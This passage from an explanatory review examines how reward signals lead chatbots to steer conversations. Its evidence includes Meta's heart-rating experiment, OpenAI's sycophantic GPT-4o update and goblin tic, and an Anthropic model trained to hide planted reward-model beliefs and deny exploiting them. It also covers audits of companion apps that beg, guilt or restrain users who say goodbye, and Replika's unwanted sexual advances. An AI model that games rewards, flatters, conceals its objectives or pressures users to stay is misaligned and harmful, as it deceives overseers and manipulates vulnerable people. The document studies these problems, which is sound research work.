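This training would make the assistant less likely to ask the woman with the tax question how she is coping. It would be more likely to name the right line, tell her she is doing great and wish her a wonderful day, perhaps before she had asked about deductions. In a similar exchange from the paper, a user says that the day is going badly, and the original model offers to listen and ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply that the reward model scored higher also offers to listen, but it leaves out that question, assures the user that tough times are temporary and ends with a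 list of resources. Some people would prefer this reply, and the resources might help, but it also makes it easier for the conversation to end there.

Premature goodbyes probably account for little of the 28% increase in hearts. The version with the larger weight used "bye" in about 2 more replies out of every 100. If those replies earned hearts at twice the average rate, as goodbyes had in the training data, they would raise hearts by about 2%. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone. Removing every unwanted "bye", the most visible symptom of reward hacking, would therefore leave most of the learned shift in place.

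### How far Meta's test goes

The experiment is strong evidence that training shifted a commercial assistant's behavior. The three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. Farewells became more common as the weight increased, and both versions trained on hearts asked fewer questions. There was also a reward gap in the training data, where messages with farewells earned more hearts. That gap comes from past conversations, so it does not show that people like unexpected goodbyes. They may have given hearts to those farewells because they came at the right time.

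The evidence that conversations changed course is weaker. Real users gave more hearts, so the training did change how they reacted. But Han and colleagues don't report how long conversations lasted with each version, what users wrote after an early goodbye, or how many returned. Some users may have left sooner, while others may have ignored the farewell and carried on, as the person typing gibberish did. Because Meta assigned users at random, comparing conversation lengths between versions would help settle the question.

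If the habit did affect people, it would have moved them toward ending the conversation, even though Meta had chosen hearts partly because they predicted return visits. Each heart applied to a single message, so the assistant's reward didn't fall if the user left afterward. On Chai, the last replies before a user left counted as failures, so a reward model trained on those labels would probably have given low scores to farewells like "Bye! Sending love!", which could be among the best replies under Meta's signal.

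The researchers limited the problem by trying several weights and choosing the smaller one, which they judged to be the better balance. They also suggest, without having tested it, that hearts should count only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness. Hearts would then count for a goodbye to someone who is leaving, but not to someone who has just said hello. This could work for obvious cases, but it depends on the helpfulness model giving a low score to replies that end the conversation when the user still has something to ask. A reply that answers the tax question correctly and then ends with a warm goodbye might score well on both measures.

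They also hope to train on other signals, including retention, engagement and trust, and on signals that cover several turns. A model rewarded for return visits might get no extra reward for saying goodbye early.

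## Developers' own investigations of unwanted habits

Meta planned its experiment with hearts in advance, but more often a company notices an odd habit in a product people already use and works backward to find the cause. Unlike outsiders, the company can look up how much reward different replies earned in training and search the conversations of millions of users. But it decides which investigations to publish and which figures to include, and readers can rarely check them.

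### How the GPT‑4o update passed its tests

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT‑4o in about a year when it withdrew the flattering version in April 2025. For such updates, OpenAI often tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates that. Each of the main changes in April had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies.

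A modest change in weights could have this effect. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.10 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.30 higher on the thumbs signal from users. If the signals have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattery lowers the total by 0.06. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it raises the total by 0.02, so training begins to reinforce it. These numbers are hypothetical because OpenAI did not publish its weights. It also did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much of the shift that signal caused.

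The update passed OpenAI's tests partly because no test required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers who tried the model by hand had no explicit instructions to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's change in tone.

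The A/B test had a different weakness, because it counted thumbs up and thumbs down, which the new model had been trained on. A model trained to earn thumbs up should earn more of them whether or not its answers have improved, so a good result could not reveal the problem.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described the April 25 update as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". OpenAI presented a form of steering as an improvement. Its two later posts about the update discuss flattery, validation and anger, but not whether the model had changed where conversations went.

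Journalists have provided a partial outside check. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The Times described the model as "too eager to keep the conversation going". It reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but that others overruled them when A/B tests showed users kept coming back. OpenAI said it launched the model because users liked it. Both accounts can be true, but people can return to a product for reasons other than liking it. According to The Decoder's summary of the same investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's key measures of success.

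*What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the article, reports that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The emails came a month before the update, so the new thumbs signal cannot explain all such conversations.

OpenAI then said that problems with a model's behavior could now block a launch even if A/B tests looked good, and it added tests for sycophancy to its release process. In its first post on the update, OpenAI also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This would discourage flattery that people tire of, but optimizing for the long term can also give a model an incentive to change the subject now to earn reward later.

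### Tracing the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates a stranger habit, ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin", in much more detail. After GPT‑5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the two words a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the increase especially alarming at the time, and it did not say how common the words had been before.

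Mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT‑5.4 in March 2026, mostly in metaphors. This time OpenAI looked at which users were seeing them. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and the prompt for the Nerdy personality included instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so goblins came up nearly 80 times as often per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT's replies.

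The playful prompt could explain some of this, but goblins also seemed to become more common with each new model. OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies with and without creature words that a model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score the replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher.

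This comparison is good evidence of a reward gap, because the replies answered the same task. Chance is an unlikely explanation. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, and if mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, replies that did so would score higher in that large a share of datasets less than 2% of the time. But OpenAI did not publish the size of the gap. Replies with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was supposed to encourage. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the same reply again would show how much the word itself affected the score, but OpenAI did not report doing this.

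OpenAI then tracked mentions of goblins during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only with the prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if they doubled in Nerdy replies, they roughly doubled in ordinary ones too, though from a much lower level.

The exponential formula does not predict this, because in it a reward given under one prompt does not change the best replies to another. A real model uses the same network for every prompt, so a habit it learns in one setting can appear in others. Steering could spread in the same way. If a developer rewarded personal questions only in a companion mode, the assistant might also start asking them when users ask about tax.

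Later training can spread a habit. Developers often reuse a model's replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and if some of those replies mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them too. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT‑5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

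OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT‑5.4 then mentioned creatures less often. But GPT‑5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned them more often than GPT‑5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, where employees had noticed it immediately. Withdrawing a feature, or even its reward, may therefore not remove a habit that has already entered the next model's training data.

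The goblins are a verbal habit that doesn't change the user's subject. If an assistant calls a missing receipt a little goblin, the user is still talking about tax. OpenAI also designed the reward to produce a personality, and did not say that user ratings played any part in it. The investigation is still relevant to the first two links, because OpenAI found a gap in reward between replies to the same task and traced the resulting habit through training into ordinary replies. The reward for goblins was unintended, as was Meta's reward for early goodbyes.

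### What the release notes leave out

OpenAI has published much less about habits closer to steering. When it updated GPT‑4o in August 2024, it said that users tended to prefer the new version, but that measuring and communicating how its replies differed was still a research problem. OpenAI could therefore have released a model with a habit it had not identified.

The notes on closing offers are also brief. On March 3, 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT‑5.3 Instant, saying that it reduced "unnecessary dead ends" and directly reflected user feedback. Thirteen days later, OpenAI released the update that cut back teaser-style phrases, including offers that began "If you want…". A model trained to avoid dead ends may have learned to finish with an offer. But OpenAI may have meant refusals by "dead ends", and it did not say whether the teasers had increased with the new model.

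Neither that announcement nor OpenAI's May announcement about unnecessary follow-up questions gives a rate, so readers can't tell how common these endings were or how much they declined. Outside researchers have had to count follow-up suggestions in conversations that users shared. OpenAI could check for a reward gap by comparing the rewards for replies with and without a teaser, as it did for goblins. It may have done so privately.

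The difference in detail is a reason to interpret published investigations carefully. An assistant's talk of goblins is harmless and funny, which makes it easy to write about. A company would find it more awkward to report that its assistant had learned to withhold information to keep people chatting, so the lack of such a report is weak evidence that no company has found this problem.

### A model with planted preferences

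OpenAI could look for goblins because people had already noticed them. In 2025, Anthropic ran an exercise to see whether researchers could discover a model's hidden objectives. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model's trainers gave it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained it further to hide them. One was that reward models give recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. Another was that they penalize a certain feature in Kotlin code.

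The trainers also taught the model to exploit these beliefs. Adding chocolate to a recipe changes the substance of the answer, unlike adding a goblin to a metaphor, although the subject is still cooking. The exercise cannot show how often ordinary training produces such behavior, because the trainers planted it. But since they know the model's hidden preferences, researchers can use it to test ways of finding them.

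*Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that an outside reviewer cannot recognize the model's beliefs from its replies alone, because the beliefs are artificial. Someone who finds an odd recipe with chocolate in it has no reason to suspect a belief about reward models. Asking the model doesn't help either. In a baseline test of an open replication, built on Meta's Llama‑3.3‑70B, the model admitted to exploiting the reward 0% of the time.

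*Diff Mining* compares the scores that two versions of a model assign to possible next words, so it can work even when the model's answers don't reveal what it learned. The words whose scores changed most are clues to what fine-tuning taught. For the model with planted beliefs, three forms of "chocolate" ranked 8th, 15th and 48th. "AI" was also near the top, which pointed to what all 52 beliefs had in common. Running the comparison on different collections of text can reveal different beliefs.

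This method would probably find mentions of goblins easily, since the word is rare. It might not find a question about how a user is coping with tax season as easily, since the question uses common words in an unexpected place. An auditor also needs both versions of the model, and for closed products such as ChatGPT only the developer has them.

### When models drift without a known reward

Conversations between two copies of a model can drift toward the same subject even when nobody has identified a reward for discussing it. For the Claude 4 system card, published in May 2025, Anthropic had two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, giving them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, they soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared 96 times per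 conversation on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. By the end, most had turned to cosmic unity, often with profuse thanks, Sanskrit or silence.

Even in automated safety tests, which gave the model specific tasks or roles, it reached the same state within 50 turns about 13% of the time. In one test, it began by planning a criminal network and ended with lines of Buddhist verse.

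Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said that it emerged "without intentional training". That rules out deliberate design, but training could still have rewarded the behavior by accident, since OpenAI had not intended to train its models to mention goblins either. The system card does not identify a cause.

One proposed explanation does not require any reward for the subject. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite the idea that each copy returns its partner's warmth slightly amplified, so that small biases compound. If every message were 10% more effusive than the last, the conversation would be about 17 times as effusive after 30 messages. People usually interrupt this process, as when the tax-form user asks about deductions again and the assistant has to return to tax.

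Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. Debates between two copies of the same model tended to end in a way characteristic of that model, whatever the topic, even when the researchers did not assign opposing sides. When different models debated, Claude Haiku shifted its partners toward its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT‑4.1 nano was easily influenced. The researchers adjusted their measurements to remove differences between topics, so the results are mainly about style and framing. They do suggest that a model's habits can influence a partner that is easily influenced, as some users may be.

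Anthropic repeated the self-conversations for its Claude Mythos Preview system card in April 2026, again with 200 conversations per model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those of two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations instead centered on uncertainty, usually about its own experience, and 55% ended with the copies repeatedly discussing their inability to stop talking. Opus 4.6 ended 57% of its conversations by trading single emoji. Anthropic did not explain why the topics changed.

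Anthropic found no blissful endings in any of its models from the 4.5 generation onward. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) let six models, each from a different company, talk to themselves for 60 messages, and several reached the same blissful state. A reward that only Anthropic uses is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the companies' models share training data and methods, and could have acquired the tendency from either.

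Comparing a model before and after its later training can narrow down the cause of a habit. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave a questionnaire about the world to two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, the pretrained model and the assistant Meta made from it. The pretrained model's answers were mostly within the human range, while the assistant described the world as less good, less safe and less alive. Something in Meta's later training caused this shift, but that training combined imitation of good replies with two preference-based methods, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

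The same approach would work for conversations. If an assistant moves from tax forms to the meaning of life over 50 turns, its developer could run the conversation again with a version trained without the suspected reward. If that version drifted just as far, the reward would not be the cause.

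## Companion apps and emotional tone: audits and randomised trials

Anyone can download a companion app and see what it does when a user tries to leave, whereas only a developer can retrain an assistant without a suspected reward. These apps are an obvious place to look for steering because their developers sell companionship, and most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. Romance is a large part of the business, and about half the users of Replika, one of the best-known apps, have romantic relationships with it, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

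### Saying goodbye to six apps

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how apps respond when a user says goodbye. The user has said they want to leave, so a reply that tries to keep them talking is easy to recognize as steering. In logs from the chatbot Cleverbot, 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations.

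For their audit, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They recorded the companion's reply and started again with a new account or a fresh conversation, 200 times per app. Two of the authors read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six kinds:

- Premature exit: the companion suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
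- Fear of missing out: it hints at something the user will get by staying.
- Emotional neglect: it implies that leaving will hurt it.
- Pressure to respond: it asks questions that demand an answer.
- Ignoring the farewell: it carries on as if the user had said nothing about leaving.
- Restraint: it says or acts out that the user may not go.

PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app, gave none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation and the farewells came from a prepared list. Each farewell came after only four exchanges, so the rates could be quite different for people who have used an app for months.

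Flourish is evidence that a companion app can let users leave without trying to stop them. But it differs from the other apps in its purpose, its legal form (it is a public benefit corporation) and its lack of paid extras, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters. Chai's developers had published tests of choosing replies by how long people kept talking, yet its companions tried to stop users from leaving less often than those of the other four commercial apps. This is only weak evidence against the idea that rewarding engagement causes the behaviour, because Chai may have changed its system since those tests and the apps offer different characters.

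### Which replies kept people talking

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether these replies work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and send it a farewell. Jessie answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

The table shows the results and how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies in the audit. The last column comes from a later experiment in which people rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that replied this way.

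| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Time stayed | Further messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
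| Emotional neglect | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative farewells kept people longer than a plain goodbye. The increase in engagement of "up to 14×" reported in the abstract is for the number of messages people sent after the most effective farewell. In that reply, Jessie said it wanted to say one more thing before the user left, which kept people for an extra 82 seconds on average. After a plain goodbye, there was less than one message for every four people. Some of the increase in messages arose because people had to write back to hear what Jessie wanted to say.

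Participants also rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why the promise of one more thing kept people in the chat. For all five replies, anger helped explain why people sent more messages, but not why they stayed longer, which fits people complaining in short bursts. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. These explanations are less certain than the increase itself, because the researchers assigned the replies at random but not the feelings.

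The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, often politely. One person, whom Jessie had begged to stay, replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". This reply would count as a success under a reward based on the number of messages.

In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. People who received that promise expected to enjoy continuing about as much as those who received a plain goodbye.

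These experiments measure a reward gap unusually well because they compare different replies at the same point in a conversation. If a developer rewarded further messages, the difference between 3.60 and 0.23 messages would create a very large reward gap. Under labels like Chai's, which required at least one or two more messages, a plain goodbye would have failed at least three-quarters of the time. A signal based on enjoyment would barely distinguish the two replies, and one based on Meta's hearts might have been higher for the goodbye.

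The experiments don't show that any app learned from such a gap. Jessie's replies were scripted, and the apps did not use the most effective tactics most often. Premature exit, the most common tactic, kept people for less than half as long as fear of missing out, which was about half as common. Training on conversation length should favor the more effective tactic. The apps could still have been trained this way, because the result also depends on what the starting model tends to write, and "leaving already?" is a common thing to say. The researchers also tested only one wording of each tactic.

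### What clinging costs the company

For the last column of the table, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an app from a fictional company. Restraint and emotional neglect made them much more inclined to quit the app. Restraint also raised their intention to criticize the app to others from 35 to 67 out of 100, and their agreement that the company deserved to be sued from 17 to 37. Fear of missing out had no significant effect on any of these measures. Participants had not used the app themselves, so their scores may not predict how many users would actually quit.

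If real users react the same way, a developer who rewarded long-term retention would have a reason to train away begging and threats, but little reason to remove the hook that keeps people talking longest. That hook is also the tactic most similar to the teasers that OpenAI cut back in ChatGPT.

People attached to a companion may react differently from people who met Jessie 15 minutes earlier. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that a companion that seems to need care can trigger the same impulses as a person who needs it, and predicts that needy replies will keep attached users in the conversation longer. If so, these experiments underestimate the effect of emotional neglect on the people most exposed to it.

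### Complaints about Replika

Some Replika users have complained that the app turns ordinary conversations sexual. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 English reviews of Replika from the US Google Play Store, covering September 2017 to October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews, kept the 35,105 with negative sentiment, and used GPT-3.5 to find complaints of sexual harassment. The model flagged 1,040 reviews. The researchers read these, discarded 240 as mistakes, and coded the other 800 by theme.

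In 177 reviews, users said that Replika had persisted after they objected. Another 106 described unwanted photo exchanges, and 93 said that flirtation had led to an offer of a paid subscription. In 85, the app's controls had failed, including downvotes, the word "stop" and the setting that makes Replika a friend or sibling. One user had chosen the brother option so that it would not flirt. But 317 reviews gave too little detail to classify.

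These reviews are good evidence that some people had this experience, but they can't show how common it was. The 800 complaints make up about 0.5% of the reviews collected, but most users never write a review, and those who do may be unusually pleased or angry. The researchers had no chat logs, so they couldn't check who had raised the subject. Reviewers can also be wrong about causes, and some believed that human employees were typing Replika's messages.

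One clue about training comes from Replika's chief executive, who wrote in 2021 that the app used its own version of GPT-2, which the company had fine-tuned based on user feedback. If many users wanted romance and rated it highly, a model trained on everyone's feedback could have learned to flirt with people who did not want it. That would also explain why some people's downvotes made no difference, although the company may not have used those votes.

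The timing and content of the complaints suggest a sales feature more than a habit the model had learned from ratings. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars became able to send selfies, and peaked at about 3% of the month's reviews that December, when the company added erotic selfies for male avatars. Several reviewers described a blurred, revealing picture followed by an offer to subscribe. One said the picture arrived by the seventh message, because the companion had "missed" them.

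Complaints fell after the company restricted sexual role-play in early 2023, under pressure from Italy's data protection authority. The drop doesn't establish what caused the behavior either, because a company can block a behavior without changing how it trained the model.

### Making a chatbot warmer or colder

To find out how an intimate tone affects people over time, researchers need to control the tone. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used activation steering, which edits a model's internal states, to create five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The warmest claimed to have feelings and experiences and showed an interest in building a relationship, while the coldest was formal and impersonal. The other three were a moderately warm version, a moderately cold version and the unmodified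 model.

They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version of the chatbot, to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier chats. Participants talked with the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

People rated the relationship-seeking versions as more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but the gap shrank from 11 points out of 100 in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Engagement ratings fell slightly for the relationship-seeking versions and rose gradually for the relationship-avoiding ones. People found the two equally helpful throughout.

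Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who used the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also felt 10 points better understood, although that feeling declined over time. By the end, they were about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in the future.

Liking and attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, not the warmest, so training on user ratings might stop short of the most effusive behavior. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model fell between the unmodified Llama and the moderately warm version. This trend alone doesn't show that user ratings caused the increase.

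The researchers also looked for people who grew sadder at parting from the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a possible sign of dependency. They found it in 23% of participants and estimate that one more person would show it for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

The warm versions lifted people's mood slightly after a conversation, but a month of chatting had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended with worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may have failed to provide a benefit rather than caused harm, because the politics group ended with better emotional health than a separate group of 1,506 people who used the chatbot only once, while the emotional group did not differ from them.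 But the researchers did not randomly assign people between the one-session and four-week studies.

For developers, the most important result may be that the warm version's advantage in ratings shrank over time. A company that compared a warm and a cold version after one session would see nearly three times the difference that remained after a month. Kirk and colleagues argue that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run. Their trial provides good evidence of a reward gap and of an effect on users' feelings, but not of a learned shift, because they changed the model's warmth directly. They also paid people to return and assigned the kind of topic, so the trial can't show which version people would choose to keep using or whether a warm one would steer a conversation about tax toward the user's marriage.

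### A chatbot more positive than its users

People may welcome it when a chatbot pulls a conversation toward a different emotional tone. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people discussed three assigned topics with a GPT-4 chatbot for about five minutes each. Another 193 wrote short journal entries on the same kinds of topics, which ranged from gratitude to guilt and depression. People rated their happiness after each conversation or entry.

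People were happier after chatting with the chatbot than after journaling on nine of twelve topics, with the largest differences on negative topics. A separate copy of GPT-4 scored the sentiment of the conversations and rated the chatbot as more positive than the user in 90% of cases. Users' messages became more positive over a conversation only when the topic was negative, and became slightly less positive when the topic was positive.

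Someone who describes a painful memory and feels better five minutes later may have gotten what they hoped for. If the tax-form user had written that she was panicking, a calm reply would change her mood and might also help her finish the form. But Heffner and colleagues note that turning a conversation toward positive things could distract people from working through a problem. The study measured happiness only right after each conversation, so its results can't show whether this happened.

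It is also unclear how much of the change in tone came from the chatbot. A person asked to describe a time they felt very low will probably start with a negative message, so later messages have more room to rise than to fall. A person asked about gratitude will probably start with a positive message, which leaves more room to fall. Users moved toward the middle in both cases, as they might have done with a neutral listener. More positive messages from the chatbot tended to come before more positive ones from the user, especially on negative topics, which is some evidence that the chatbot influenced tone. Comparing it with a deliberately neutral chatbot would be a better test.

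The researchers told GPT-4 to be "an empathic and therapeutic chatbot" and to put users' emotional well-being first. These instructions explain more simply than training on human feedback, which the researchers suggest, why the chatbot directs conversations toward positive content. Both could have contributed, since OpenAI had trained the model on human feedback, but the study did not include a version without the instructions.

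### Causes that outsiders can't separate

Two studies from 2026, an audit and a set of interviews, found more ways that companion apps keep people using them. The audit, *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), used a fixed script to test Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, and recorded designs that serve the company at the user's expense. HiWaifu showed a pop-up suggesting similar characters whenever a user closed a chat. Linky had daily tasks and slot-machine games, and Paradot had a "dating space" with ready-made role-play scenarios. Features like these can lead people toward intimacy or longer sessions even if the model has learned nothing from their reactions.

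For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and made unwanted sexual advances. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers say that the systems "are designed to hold onto users tightly", but chats and interviews can't show what the designers intended or rewarded. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships online, so their sample probably included more people with striking experiences than a random one would have.

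A companion that begs a user to stay could have picked up the habit in several ways:

- A developer may have written an instruction to show affection or keep the conversation going.
- On apps with many characters, a character's description may call for jealousy. De Freitas and colleagues chose popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and users may have made possessive ones popular.
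- The model may have learned from novels and role-play, in which lovers often plead with each other. Chai's developers tuned their early chatbot on novels.
- Training may have rewarded replies that kept people talking.

De Freitas and colleagues do not establish why companion characters beg users to stay. An outsider could test one possible cause by setting up a character with the same neutral description on several apps and saying goodbye to each. If the character begged on only some apps, its description could not fully explain the begging. The outsider would still need to see each app's hidden instructions and training to tell the other possible causes apart.

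Courts and regulators can demand such records, but their public cases have so far revealed little about training. In October 2026, Kentucky's attorney general filed an unredacted version of a lawsuit against Character.AI. Horwitz (2026) reports in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* that the state says the company designed its products "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". The filing quotes chatbots that encouraged self-harm, though it is unclear how those chats came about. Horwitz does not mention a reward signal, and a company can put engagement first through features and instructions alone.

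In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled a lawsuit by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself after a Character.AI chatbot allegedly encouraged him to. No trial will now test the evidence in that case. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), which may make its training records harder to obtain. Italy fined Replika €5 million over data protection, citing inadequate age checks (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*).

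Chai published the reward models from its engagement tests, so researchers can already run one useful test without a court order. They could pair each farewell from the audit with a plain goodbye and a manipulative reply, and see which reply the reward models score higher. If the manipulative replies scored higher, they could then run the chatbot with and without the reward model and count how often each version pressed people to stay.

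## Finding steering in conversation logs

ChatGPT users can ask OpenAI for a copy of their past conversations, a right that European data protection law guarantees. Karnam and colleagues paid 300 people in the United States and four European countries to request and donate their histories. Their dataset of about 825,000 turns, each a user's message and ChatGPT's reply, makes this the largest direct study of how often an assistant suggests where a conversation should go next.

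Donated histories have an advantage over public collections of chats because they cover the same people for a long time. The donors had used ChatGPT for almost two years on average. In WildChat, a large public collection, about 95% of users appear in only one conversation, and they knew while writing that others would see it. But the donors were unusually heavy users, since each needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days to take part.

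### Followed and ignored suggestions

To find steering, the researchers gave GPT-4o each ChatGPT reply and the user's next message. They used it to classify whether the user had taken up a suggestion at the end of the reply or given information that ChatGPT had requested. Users did so in 18.3% of turns. They ignored a suggestion or question in another 24.6%, and the reply contained neither in the remaining 57.1%.

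GPT-4o also classified the role that users gave ChatGPT. Users followed at least one suggestion in 42.3% of conversations where they treated it as a companion, 34.4% where they treated it as an assistant, and 25.3% where they treated it as an advisor. The share of all conversations in which users followed a suggestion rose from about 11% before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 to almost 50% afterward.

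Part of that rise may come from how the researchers counted. A conversation counts if the user follows even one suggestion, so longer conversations have more chances to count. If users followed a suggestion on 5% of turns, 14% of three-turn conversations and 46% of twelve-turn conversations would contain at least one. Karnam and colleagues found that conversations with a followed suggestion grew longer after GPT-4o, and they suggest that steering deepens engagement. Their measure would produce some of the correlation between followed suggestions and length even if suggestions had no effect on length. However, the share of individual turns in which users followed a suggestion also rose, so length can't explain the whole increase.

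People were also using ChatGPT differently. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the share of conversations about programming fell by half and the share devoted to role-play nearly tripled. GPT-4o made voice conversations more natural, and people treated ChatGPT as a companion far more often when they spoke than when they typed.

The labels contain many errors too. Two researchers labeled 262 turns from 50 conversations by hand, a third settled their disagreements, and GPT-4o's labels matched the final ones 75% of the time. If the true share of each label is close to the reported share, a program that always answered "no suggestion" would have been right about 57% of the time. The researchers don't break the errors down by type, so readers can't tell whether GPT-4o overcounted or undercounted followed suggestions.

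Karnam and colleagues' definition is so broad that even perfect labels would not separate steering from ordinary help. It covers necessary questions about tax as well as a question about how the user is coping. Only the question about coping changes the subject, and a reader cannot tell from the conversation whether ChatGPT asked it because such questions had earned reward.

### Who is leading the conversation

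*Effective Social Chatbot Strategies for Increasing User Initiative* (Hardy, Paranjape and Manning, 2021), a study of chatbots that let the user lead, provides a finer measure. It grades a user's message on five levels, according to how much the message changes the conversation's direction. The table applies these levels to possible replies from the tax-form user after the assistant asks how she is coping.

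| User's initiative | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| None | "I'm not sure." |
| Low | "I'm a bit tired." |
| Medium | "I'm tired. My husband and I keep arguing about money." |
| High | "Can I deduct my laptop?" |
| Abrupt | "This isn't helping. I want to talk about my taxes." |

The same words can show more or less initiative depending on the context. Someone who says "I love dogs" shows little initiative if the bot has just asked about their favorite animal, but more if it has asked what they would like to talk about.

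In the medium-initiative reply, both sides helped to change the subject. The assistant's question about coping brought up the user's personal life, and she chose to mention her marriage. A count of who first used the word "marriage" would attribute the change to her alone. Standard methods for detecting topic shifts also miss the assistant's role. In the task that *Beyond Continuity* (2026) describes, a program decides whether the user's latest message changes the topic of the preceding turns. If those turns include the question about coping, the program finds no change, and if they don't, it attributes the change to the user.

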